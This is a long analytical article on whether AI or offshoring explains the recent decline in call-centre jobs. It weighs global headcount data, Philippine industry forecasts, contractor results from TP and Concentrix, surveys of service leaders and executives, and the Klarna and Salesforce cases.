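Differences in wages complicate the test, because an AI system that is cheaper than a representative in Ohio may cost more than a representative in Manila. If companies replaced only their staff in Ohio, rich countries would lose jobs first, just as they would with offshoring. The clearest difference would be in the total number of call-centre jobs worldwide, which would fall if AI replaced workers but not if their jobs moved abroad.

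| Cause | High-income countries | Outsourcing countries | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshoring alone | Fall | Rise | Little change |
| AI, where wages are high | Fall | Little change | Fall |
| AI everywhere | Fall | Fall | Fall |

### The world total

Worldwide call-centre headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

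Revelio Labs builds its headcounts largely from public online profiles that list people's employers and job titles. It sorts the titles into occupations and weights the profiles, because software engineers are much more likely to have one than call-centre workers. It also has to allow for people who are slow to update their profiles after changing jobs. A 5.3% change is small enough for errors in these corrections to matter. If call-centre workers became less likely to keep a profile, for example, the count could fall without any loss of jobs.

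In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount moved in line with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or fallen while the rest of white-collar work has kept growing. A general hiring slump or a general loss of interest in online profiles should have affected both groups, so the difference makes these less likely explanations for the decline. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of conversational AI from that of apps and websites that let customers help themselves.

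Offshoring alone doesn't explain these results, because it should have added call-centre jobs in middle-income countries as a group. It could still explain part of the early decline in rich countries. *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도* (이, 2026), a South Korean news article, describes a Goldman Sachs report with a similar pattern. Job growth has slowed since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI, including call centres. The slowdown is clearest in rich countries such as Germany, Australia and the United States.

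Revelio Labs also tracked where people go when they leave call centres in middle-income countries. Of those who take another job, 10.8% move into technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures include people who chose to leave, so they don't measure what happens to workers who lose their jobs to AI. But they suggest that growth in better-paid office jobs won't help most call-centre workers much.

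### The case that offshore jobs are still growing

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, draws the opposite conclusion from Philippine figures. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Slok used data from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines, which represents the country's outsourcing companies. Employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to about 2 million. Slok explains this with the Jevons argument that AI makes call-centre work cheaper, so "companies are buying more of it, not less".

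The growth is real, but AI didn't necessarily cause it. Much of it came before ChatGPT, and the growth rate has fallen. A near-doubling over nine years means average growth of about 7% a year, while the economist J.C. Punongbayan puts growth in 2025 at 3.7% in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). If AI were making companies buy much more call-centre work, we would expect growth to speed up as the technology improved.

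Punongbayan also points out that a growing industry may still have lost jobs to AI, because it might have grown faster without AI. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, reports that the research firm Cavell expects the number of human contact-centre agents worldwide to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029, but also expects automation to prevent another 1.9 million jobs. On those figures, AI would eliminate more than half of the growth that would otherwise have occurred. Cavell's forecast may already be too optimistic, since Revelio Labs finds that the global workforce is shrinking.

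### What unemployment can reveal

Slok also cites unemployment, which fell between 2021 and July 2026 from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India. He argues that if AI were displacing white-collar workers at scale, the job losses would show up first in these two countries, because outsourcing accounts for a large share of their employment.

The share is too small for this to work. The Philippine labour force is roughly 50 million people, and the outsourcing industry's 1.9 million workers make up about 4% of it. Suppose a tenth of the country's 1.68 million contact-centre jobs disappeared and none of the 168,000 people found other work:

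*168,000 ÷ 50,000,000 ≈ 0.3 percentage points*

Unemployment would rise from about 5% to 5.3%, or by less than 0.2 points if half of the workers who lost their jobs found other ones. Changes in the rest of the economy could easily hide a rise that small. The four-point fall in unemployment since 2021 represents about 2 million people, more than the outsourcing industry employs. That fall began during the pandemic, when unemployment was unusually high.

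In India, the national unemployment rate is even less informative. The labour force is around 600 million, so a one-point change in the rate represents about 6 million people. In both countries, many people who can't get a call-centre job take informal or worse-paid work, and the statistics count them as employed. The unemployment figures rule out an economy-wide collapse of white-collar work, but they would look much the same if call centres had cut a tenth of their staff.

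### Why the two counts differ

Slok and Revelio Labs count different jobs. The figure of 2 million, rounded from 1.9 million, covers the whole Philippine outsourcing industry, including IT services and back-office work such as accounting. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) gives a lower figure for the contact-centre segment, taken from the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, which represents contact centres. That figure rose by about 60,000 in 2025, but it also includes other business processing. If a company moved someone from answering phones to checking insurance claims, the industry's total would stay the same, but a count of call-centre workers could fall.

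The Philippine series also ends earlier, in 2025. The Revelio Labs data appear to run to mid-2026 and include the steepest decline in that series. AI systems that can act on a customer's account improved a good deal between those dates.

Even if both counts used the same definitions and dates, Philippine jobs could grow while the world total shrank. If the world had 16 million call-centre workers at the peak, a 5.3% fall would be about 850,000 jobs, 14 times the number the Philippines added in 2025. Many middle-income countries also have call centres that mainly serve local customers. When a Brazilian bank automates its support, Brazil loses jobs that were never outsourced from abroad. Stalled employment across middle-income countries therefore doesn't show that the outsourcing business has stalled.

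The Philippine increase is also large enough for offshoring to remain a possible explanation for American losses. Outside retail, the United States lost 43,000 to 98,000 customer-service jobs between 2024 and 2025. The 60,000 new Philippine jobs could match much of that loss, though some serve other countries and some aren't in customer service.

### The Philippine forecasts for 2026 and 2028

The Philippine association expects the industry to grow by about 3% in 2026. In 2022 it aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, but in July 2026 it cut the target to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to Sellers. The low end of that range is 50,000 fewer jobs than the industry had in 2025. Jack Madrid, then the association's president, blamed the cut on AI adoption, changes in what clients buy, and competition from other countries.

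| | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per job |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025, actual | $40.0bn | 1.90m | $21,100 |
| 2026, forecast | $42.3bn | 1.96m | $21,600 |
| 2028, original target | $59.0bn | 2.50m | $23,600 |
| 2028, new high estimate | $50.5bn | 2.14m | $23,600 |
| 2028, new low estimate | $43.3bn | 1.85m | $23,400 |

The association reduced its revenue and job targets by almost the same proportion, so the revenue it expects per job has hardly changed. If it had expected Philippine companies to use AI to do the planned work with fewer people, it should have cut the job target by a larger proportion than the revenue target. The new targets look more like a forecast that these companies will get less work, which could happen if clients automate their own support or choose India or Egypt instead. AI could also lower the price of each contact, and revenue per job might then stay flat even as each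 worker handled more contacts.

The original target was ambitious. The Straits Times calculates that employment would have had to grow by 9.6% a year from its 2025 level to reach it, compared with about 4% a year for the new high estimate. The industry was already falling short of the original target, so the 360,000 to 650,000 jobs removed from it partly reflect that shortfall and are not an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

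Madrid said the association's strategy had shifted from adding jobs to developing skills for AI and more valuable work (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) finds that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows.

### What the large contractors report

TP, the French company formerly called Teleperformance, runs support centres around the world. In its *2026 first half results* (2026), total revenue fell by 1.7% after adjusting for exchange rates and acquisitions, but customer care, the company's largest business, grew by a low single-digit percentage in both of its main regions.

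The fall came largely from content moderation, the work of checking what people post online. TP blames the decline there on "accelerated automation" and stronger competition. Without moderation, group revenue would have risen by 1.7%. Based on the two growth rates, moderation brought in roughly €160 million less than in the same half of 2025. TP's accounts therefore show a sharp loss of work that the company links to automation, but so far not in customer care.

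TP also blames offshoring for some of its weak revenue. Suppose a client pays $30 an hour for a representative in the United States and $12 for one in India. If TP moves 5% of its customer-care work from the United States to India, revenue falls by 3% although the same number of people are working. To report 2% growth after such a move, TP would need to do about 5% more work. The number of representatives could therefore be growing faster than care revenue, unless prices have risen or some of the revenue now comes from AI.

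TP's spending supports its account. Its *2025 Annual Results* (2026) attributes an increase in capital spending mainly to offshore sites, and reports that growth in India accelerated during the year. In the first half of 2026, TP's business remained strong in India and grew rapidly in Egypt, so a large contractor was still winning work in at least those two countries.

TP's savings target is weaker evidence that AI is replacing representatives than it may seem. In February 2026 TP aimed to save at least €100 million a year through an AI and efficiency programme. By July it had raised the target to between €150 and €170 million and expected to spend €120 to €140 million on restructuring in 2026. Revelio Labs cites the target as an example of call-centre operators pursuing savings through AI. But the target is only about 1.6% of TP's annual revenue, and TP says the latest increase comes from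 trimming administrative and other overheads. The chief executive of TaskUs, another contractor, has predicted much larger savings, saying that AI systems able to act by themselves could cut customer-support costs by 25 to 50%.

TP's revenue fell by 1.2% in the third quarter, as it had in the second, but rose by 2% excluding moderation work, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026). TP now expects revenue to fall by 1.5% to 2.5% in 2026, after earlier forecasting growth of up to 2%. More than 35% of its clients use at least one of its AI products. At Concentrix, one of TP's main rivals, quarterly revenue also fell by 1.2%, to $2.45 billion, and the company expected $2.44 billion in the next quarter, according to StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026).

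These results don't suggest that the industry has suddenly lost a fifth of its work. But contractors sell AI as well as labour, so a company could keep its revenue steady while employing fewer people. Headcounts by country would measure job losses better than revenue does, especially if they separated representatives from moderators and the people who prepare data for AI developers.

### When AI helps companies move work abroad

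AI can also make offshoring easier, in which case the two explanations overlap. Language has limited which jobs companies can move. A Swedish retailer, for example, has needed people who can answer customers in Swedish, and most of them live in Sweden and earn Swedish wages. With translation software, a customer can write in Swedish to a representative in Cairo who reads and answers in English. The job in Sweden disappears because of AI, but someone in Cairo now does the work, so the number of jobs worldwide doesn't change.

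Accent software could do something similar for phone calls by altering a representative's pronunciation as they speak. TP has partnered with Sanas, which sells such software. If American customers find representatives in India easier to understand, companies have less reason to pay for staff in the United States.

In Rogelberg's article, the economist Emma Harrington discusses how language affects trade in labour between countries. The article cites a study in which machine translation increased exports on eBay by 17.5%. The effect on support work could be quite different, because buying goods such as a used camera requires less conversation than settling a complaint. In support centres, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the tool that suggested replies improved representatives' English fluency, particularly among those outside the United States. It also helped the least skilled representatives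 most, which could make it easier to replace experienced American staff with beginners abroad.

Translation software hasn't yet eliminated human interpreters' work. LanguageLine Solutions, TP's interpreting business, billed for more minutes in the second quarter of 2026, although TP is adding AI to that business too. LanguageLine's revenue fell slightly in 2025, which TP attributed to difficult conditions in the United States.

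Companies may eventually use AI to replace the offshore workers it first helped them hire. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has started to take over tasks in both countries. How far automation spreads depends partly on price. According to figures in Rogelberg, Philippine call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with about $2,866 in the United States, so AI has to be much cheaper to compete with them. Gartner predicts that by 2030 solving a customer problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore representatives cost now. Fin currently charges a third of that, so prices would have to rise a long way for the prediction to come true.

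American policy could change this comparison. Congress is considering a Keep Call Centers in America Bill, and the Federal Communications Commission has proposed measures to bring support work back to the United States. Punongbayan thinks the prospect of restrictions could make clients delay expansion in the Philippines before any rule takes effect, so a fall in Philippine hiring might have nothing to do with AI. Restrictions could also speed up automation, because a company that could no longer send its calls to Manila would have to choose between AI and representatives at American wages, and AI saves the most money when it replaces workers at those wages.

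## What service managers and executives tell surveys

Employment records show how many customer-service representatives work in a country, but not why a company has fewer of them. Several organisations have asked the managers who made the staffing decisions, since they should know. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Gartner has surveyed service leaders about AI and job cuts most often. Its latest survey, in July and August 2026, covered 275 customer service and support leaders, according to the French news report *Bien que l'on s'attende à ce que l'IA entraîne une réduction*. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21% of them said their organisations had cut representatives because of AI. The average cut at those organisations was 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months.

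### From companies to jobs

If every company employed the same number of representatives, the loss across all of them would be

*21% × 16.7% ≈ 3.5%*

or about 2.3% a year. The number of US representatives fell by 4.8% in the year to May 2025, so if Gartner's respondents were typical of US employers, AI would explain a little under half of a decline that fast. The comparison is rough. The two periods barely overlap, and the 16.7% rests on answers from about 58 people.

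Companies also differ in size. The total loss would be 5.8% if those that cut staff because of AI employed twice as many representatives as the others, and 2.0% if they employed half as many.

The 3.5% may include some anticipatory cuts and may omit contractors' staff. It also leaves out people whom companies would have hired without AI. In an earlier survey, Gartner (2025) found that 55% of service leaders had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. If contacts at these leaders' centres had grown by 10% and AI had handled all the growth, the centres would have avoided hiring the equivalent of 5.5% of all representatives, more than the 3.5% that companies cut.

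Job losses from hiring freezes are easy to overlook. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a freeze, while 20% were using forced reductions. The survey also found that 39% were moving representatives to other parts of the business, which shrinks the support centre without putting anyone out of work.

Even if every company that cut staff because of AI also froze hiring, another 24% of leaders had a freeze but reported no such cut. If 11% of representatives leave in a year, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections imply, a year-long freeze at those companies would remove a further 2.6% of all jobs. Some of the freezes may have been too recent to have much effect, or may have had nothing to do with AI. But a manager whose team has shrunk from 100 people to 95 through departures, without dismissals, may well call it stable.

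### One survey, several headlines

Gartner's previous survey covered 321 service leaders worldwide in September and October 2025. The same leaders gave quite different answers depending on how the questions were worded.

| What the leaders said | Share |
|---|---:|
| They had reduced representatives because of AI | 20% |
| They had made AI-related layoffs or planned them by March 2027 | 31% |
| They were reducing headcount gradually through attrition | 63% |
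| They expected fewer representatives within 18 months | Over 80% |

Gartner has published both figures, so people can quote the 20% to play down AI's effect or the 80% to play it up. Gartner (2026) put the layoffs in the headline of a press release dated 27 April. In the version dated the next day, Gartner (2026) led with the 85% of leaders who were giving representatives more responsibilities.

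The 63% is hard to reconcile with the 20%. Some leaders may have counted reductions they had planned but not yet made, or may not have considered unfilled posts a reduction "due to AI". Either way, the lowest figure probably understates how many companies were shrinking their teams.

The share of leaders who had cut staff because of AI hardly changed between the two surveys, rising from 20% to 21%. With samples this small, the true share could have risen by about 7 percentage points or fallen by about 5. The expected cuts have at least been slow to arrive, since more than half of the 18 months had passed by the summer of 2026. However, some of the leaders who expected fewer representatives may have expected this for reasons other than AI.

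Managers in other fields have also overestimated AI's effect on staffing. According to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of the business people it surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. By then, the share expecting cuts over the following year had risen to 39%.

Pressure from executives may explain some of this optimism about cuts. Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reports that 91% of the 321 leaders surveyed were under such pressure to implement AI. Managers whose bosses expect savings have a reason to plan for a smaller team before they know whether the software works.

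Tight budgets also put pressure on managers to cut staff. In a survey of 199 service leaders in April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) found that AI spending had risen by 38% while total service budgets had risen by 2%. If AI previously made up 5% of a budget, the increase would use up almost all of that growth. If it made up 10%, spending on everything else, including wages, would have to fall by 2%. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, reports other Gartner research indicating that companies fund many AI projects by cutting staff. Some of the cuts that service leaders attribute to AI may have been made to pay for it.

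### Rehiring

In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire staff "to perform similar functions, but under different job titles".

In the 2026 survey, 7% of all the leaders surveyed had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to within 18 months. If all the rehiring had been at companies that cut staff because of AI, a third of those companies would already have rehired. But the published results don't show whether the rehiring followed AI-related cuts, and some companies may have been reversing cuts they made when sales were weak.

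The forecast is also easy to fulfil. Suppose 100 companies each dismiss 100 representatives, and half of the companies later rehire ten each. Gartner's forecast would be correct, yet 95% of the lost jobs would still be gone. Support centres also hire constantly to replace leavers, so a company could recruit someone for similar work without having changed its mind about AI. The new job titles would make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a hire was a routine replacement or a reversal of the cuts.

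A forecast that counts people is more informative. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. The forecast covers all occupations and implies that the other 70% would not be rehired by then.

An older Gartner forecast, sometimes confused with these, is about companies abandoning planned cuts rather than rehiring after making them. Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to significantly cut their service workforce would abandon the plan.

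Rehiring doesn't always bring work back to the same place. *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired*, by heidicusters, cites a Forrester report in which 55% of employers regretted laying people off because of AI. Forrester expected employers to reverse about half of those layoffs, often by hiring abroad or at lower pay. A company that replaced 100 representatives in Ohio with a chatbot, then hired 60 in Manila when the chatbot struggled, would count as having rehired, even though it would have offshored most of the work.

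Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, says companies are rehiring because they cut staff "based on expected AI value rather than demonstrated results". That seems plausible and fits individual reversals such as Commonwealth Bank's. But Gartner sells advice to service managers, who would generally prefer to be told to keep their teams.

### Cuts made before the AI works

The main source on how often companies cut staff in anticipation of AI is Davenport and Srinivasan's January 2026 article in *Harvard Business Review*, which draws on a survey of 1,006 executives around the world. According to Rumage's summary, 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of what AI would do, 29% were hiring fewer people than normal, and only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use.

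The survey is good evidence that anticipatory cuts are common and that large cuts based on working AI were rare in early 2026. It doesn't show that anticipatory cuts are 30 times as common as cuts based on working AI, because the 2% counts only large cuts, while the 60% also includes smaller ones. A company that installed a chatbot and then let 3% of its staff go would not be counted in the 2%.

The executives also came from companies in general, not from support centres. Customer service is probably further ahead than most functions, since companies already had systems that could finish some contacts without staff. Executives who cut jobs "because of AI" in other parts of a business had less working software to support that explanation.

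Many companies made these decisions before their AI spending had produced much return. Tim Walsh of the accounting firm KPMG, quoted in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), said that most could not yet see a return on the AI they were deploying. In KPMG's worldwide survey of chief executives in the summer of 2025, 35% nonetheless planned AI-related reductions in some areas over the next two to five years.

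The survey answers don't show whether the executives were sincere. An executive who had hired too many people in 2021 could report cutting staff in anticipation of AI as easily as one who really expected AI to take over the work.

### Effects across whole companies

The most careful survey, *Firm Data on AI* (2026), finds very little effect so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with three central banks and an Australian university to question executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In the American and British panels, staff recruited the executives by phone, checked who they were and did not pay them.

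The executives were asked how adopting AI had affected their number of employees over the past three years. More than 90% said it had made no difference. Some of the rest reported increases and others reductions, so the average effect was close to zero.

| Country | Past three years | Next three years (expected) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| Britain | −0.14% | −1.4% |
| All four countries | About zero | −0.7% |

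These averages are approximate because executives chose from five broad answers. Yotzov and colleagues counted every reduction of more than 5% as 7.5%, and every smaller one as 2.5%.

The question also covered the whole company, which makes it a poor guide to customer service. If AI lets a company with 1,000 employees halve its support team of 20, the company loses 10 jobs, or 1% of its workforce, and its finance director may well answer that AI has had no effect.

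Even the tiny American average could include serious losses for customer-service representatives. The United States has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, so 0.09% is about 120,000 jobs, nearly as many as the 130,180 customer-service jobs lost in the year to May 2025. The match is a coincidence, and the survey doesn't indicate which jobs were lost.

Executives expect much larger effects in the next three years, and British executives have become more pessimistic about jobs. The reduction in employment they expect from AI rose from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% in the later survey. Those in wholesale and retail expected the largest reduction, 2%. About two-thirds of the expected British losses would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving or being dismissed, so layoff counts would miss most of the losses.

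Forecasts like these are only partly reliable. In one of the panels, companies that expected their workforce to grow by 10 percentage points more than others grew by only about 4.7 points more. Those were ordinary year-ahead forecasts, and McKinsey's results suggest that managers are worse at predicting the effects of AI.

Two other surveys suggest where the losses are. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, found little sign of a near-term fall in overall employment, but a decline in routine clerical jobs. Larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest growth. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), based on a business survey from November 2025, lists customer service, office support and translation among the roles that companies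 had reduced. New jobs managing AI made up for some of the losses.

### Why the results range from under 10% to 80%

Some surveys find far more job cuts. In a survey by the business magazine Chief Executive, 31% of companies reported that they had already cut staff because of AI. *‘AI Won’t Take Your Job’ and Other Things CEOs Say* (Zepeda, 2026) describes a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 80% of whom had cut staff.

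| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Executives at nearly 6,000 companies in four countries | AI had changed the number of employees, up or down, over three years | Under 10% |
| Business people in McKinsey's survey | AI had reduced headcount in the past year | 14% |
| 275 service leaders | They had cut representatives because of AI | 21% |
| Companies in the magazine's survey | They had reduced headcount thanks to AI | 31% |
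| 1,006 executives worldwide | They had cut staff in anticipation of AI | 60% |
| 350 executives at very large companies already using AI | They had cut staff | 80% |

All the companies behind the 80% figure were already using AI agents or other automation. As Zepeda reports it, the figure isn't limited to cuts caused by AI, and large companies cut jobs for many reasons. The companies that cut most had almost the same financial returns as those that cut least, which makes the cuts harder to justify by the savings.

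The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap between 60% and under 10%. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the effect of *adopting* AI. An executive who dismissed people because of AI the company had not yet adopted could truthfully answer "none" to them and "yes" to Davenport and Srinivasan. But the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain, so the surveys must also have reached quite different companies.

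Respondents have reasons to shade their answers. An executive who approved a costly AI project may credit it with savings that came from falling sales. A service manager who wants to protect the team may describe the same project as a way to help staff. Managers may also not know the answer. If the finance department freezes hiring across a company, the head of the support centre may never learn whether AI influenced the decision.

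The 21% from Gartner's service leaders is the most useful figure here because the respondents run support centres. It probably understates the share of companies where AI has reduced the need for representatives, since it seems to miss many hiring freezes and avoided hires. But it could overstate the share where AI has actually taken over representatives' work, because it may include cuts made in anticipation of what AI will do.

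### Managers who say they play up AI

In one poll, managers appear to admit to AI washing. Resume.org, a CV-writing website, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025. Its press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026), reports that 59% "admit they emphasize AI" when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes. According to HR Dive, the reason they endorsed was that this "plays better with stakeholders than saying the real reason is financial constraints".

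That wording combines three claims: that the company stresses AI, that it does so for appearance's sake, and that the real reason is money. A manager who agreed with only the first had no good way to answer. Most of the 59% also chose a weaker option. Of all respondents, 42% said this described their company "somewhat", and only 17% said it did so exactly.

A company that emphasises AI may still be describing a real effect. In the same poll, 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and another 45% reported little or no effect on staffing. The 59% who emphasised AI and the 45% who saw little or no effect add up to 104%, so at least 4% of respondents did both, and as many as 45% could have. That range is too wide to show whether AI washing is rare or routine.

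The sample is weak as well. Resume.org used Pollfish, which surveys people online through their phones and other devices, and relied on screening questions to find hiring managers. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of specialised groups were impostors. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but it is hard to rule out in an anonymous online poll. Even real hiring managers may have little to do with what their company tells investors.

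Resume.org's poll results also vary with the wording of the question. *6 in 10 Companies Plan To Lay Off Employees in 2026*, a September 2025 poll, found that 28% of respondents said their companies had already replaced jobs with AI. In a poll three months later, only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles.

Laid-off workers report hearing about AI much less often than the 59% would suggest. People Matters reports that in a poll by Resume Genius, another CV company, 15% said their employer had told them that AI had replaced or eliminated their job. Cost cutting was the most common explanation, at 37%. Employers may give investors a different reason from the one they give staff, and people who were never hired because of a hiring freeze would not have been given a reason.

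## Four companies that linked support cuts to AI

Klarna, Salesforce, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Uber have all publicly linked smaller support teams to AI. Outsiders can check at least part of what these companies said, whereas readers of a survey have to take each manager's answer on trust.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its new AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. HubSpot's *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished* repeats the company's figures for the first month. The assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, held 2.3 million conversations. Repeat enquiries fell by 25%, customers got an answer nine minutes sooner, and satisfaction stayed the same. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* puts the assistant's share of Klarna's chats at about two-thirds.

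Klarna's figure of 700 agents is plausible. It implies about 3,300 conversations a month for each agent. At the staffing rates used earlier, an agent has 102 hours a month for customers. That allows just under two minutes per conversation, or four to six minutes if the agent handles two or three at once. So Klarna doesn't seem to have reached 700 by assuming long conversations. It may still have counted customers who would otherwise have found the answer in the app.

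Klarna outsources customer-service work (Fortune, 2024), so any jobs the assistant eliminated would largely have been at contractors. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees* says Klarna expected its customer-service staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300. This is a weak source, a short summary of other news, and the drop of exactly 700 may just restate Klarna's claim that the assistant did the work of 700 agents. The assistant handled two-thirds of the chats, but if the 3,000 figure is right, it did less than a quarter of the work. That would make sense if human agents kept the harder chats and the phone calls.

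#### The hiring freeze

Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from 5,527 employees in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. The 47% drop includes employees of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many customer-service jobs AI replaced.

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has said that the company made no layoffs directly because of AI. *AI is being used as a scapegoat for downsizing* (Fudzilla, 2025) reports that he called AI "only part of the story" but said Klarna had stopped hiring in 2023 "largely due to AI". The headcounts fit this account. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that about 20% of Klarna's employees leave each year. At that rate, a company of 5,527 people that hired nobody would have about 2,830 left after three years.

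However, Munis also gives a higher starting figure of more than 7,000 employees in 2022. Three years of attrition would have reduced 7,000 employees to about 3,600, so if the higher figure is right, something besides the freeze cut several hundred more jobs.

The hiring freeze also began in 2023, before the assistant existed, so the decision must have rested partly on what managers expected from AI, or on other pressures. Klarna had been losing money since 2019, when it expanded into the United States, and Fortune (2024) reported in February 2024 that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had reduced its loss by 76% the year before. Fabian Stephany of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by Fudzilla, considers Klarna a prime example of a company that hired too many people during the pandemic.

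Klarna's statements in 2024 sounded more like job cuts. According to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024), the company said it had "reduced hundreds of jobs" and expected to lose more as AI handled customers' queries. This is consistent with Siemiatkowski's later statement if the jobs were posts that Klarna left empty. But readers in 2024 could easily have concluded that Klarna had dismissed hundreds of people and given their work to a chatbot.

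#### The return to human agents

In 2025 Klarna announced a plan to hire human agents, and for a week headlines called its AI strategy a failure. Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, replied that AI was getting more of the customer-service work, not less, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Under the plan, people would serve customers who wanted special attention while AI answered the easy questions. Sacra describes a test in which Klarna recruited agents from its own customers and let them log in when demand was high. These agents cost less to keep on standby than permanent staff.

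Klarna's later figures support Siemiatkowski. In November 2025 he said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). If that was one year's saving, each agent's work had cost about $70,000 a year, which is a lot for outsourced staff. If the saving built up over the 21 months since launch, the annual cost per agent was a more believable $40,000.

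Two years after Klarna launched its AI assistant, its spending on customer service and operations was rising. Klarna (2026) reported costs of $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier. Revenue grew by 27%, so these costs fell from 6.2% of revenue to 5.6%. But active customers grew by only 8%, so Klarna spent about 5% more per customer. These costs cover more than support, and Klarna has raised pay considerably. They might also have grown faster without the assistant.

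Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reports that Klarna's revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter and that its net loss was smaller than a year earlier. Siemiatkowski expects the company to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, still without layoffs. If 20% of staff kept leaving each year and Klarna hired nobody, it would fall below 2,000 in less than two years. If it took until 2030 to get there, it could replace about half of the people who leave.

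Klarna fits two of the six kinds of cut. Its AI assistant has probably taken over work from contractors' staff, which is displacement. The fall in Klarna's own headcount looks like the result of a hiring freeze that began partly in anticipation of AI, though the company may have had too many employees anyway.

### Salesforce

Salesforce sells business software, including Agentforce, the AI system that answers questions on its own help site. In a podcast interview around the start of September 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had cut his support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads". Mitchell (2025) reports in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that the AI had handled 1.5 million conversations by then and people about as many, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

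Salesforce said it had fewer support cases and so no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", according to a statement in KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says*. It had also moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and similar work. This explanation was milder than many reports, which described 4,000 people losing their jobs to AI.

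That explanation doesn't account for the full decline. Salesforce says it introduced Agentforce at the start of 2025, about eight months before the interview. Even if "hundreds" means 900 people, another 3,100 left the support team in some other way. If they all left through attrition in those eight months, support staff were leaving at a rate of nearly 50% a year. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the decline from 9,000 began before Agentforce, that Salesforce dismissed some of the staff, or that Benioff's round numbers were imprecise. The company had been cutting jobs for other reasons. It dismissed about 700 people in 2024, and in February 2025 KTVU reported that it would cut 1,000 jobs to focus on hiring for AI roles.

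The conversation counts also don't show how much work the AI took over. If 5,000 people handled 1.5 million conversations in eight months, each handled about 300, or fewer than two per working day. The average would be lower if the team was larger for most of that time. People who handle so few conversations probably deal with long technical problems, such as a failed connection between two databases.

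Salesforce later reported that Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of them. At that rate, it would have resolved about 945,000 of the 1.5 million. If each had taken as much work as one of the conversations handled by people, the AI would have done the work of about 3,150 people, not far short of 4,000. But a quick question typed into a help site probably takes far less work, so the real number was probably much smaller.

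Benioff had a reason to make the saving sound large, because Salesforce sells Agentforce. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* quotes him calling Salesforce "customer zero" for the product. A 44% cut in Salesforce's own support staff would appeal to companies considering it. Salesforce has since bought Fin, so it has even more to gain from the claim that AI can do support work.

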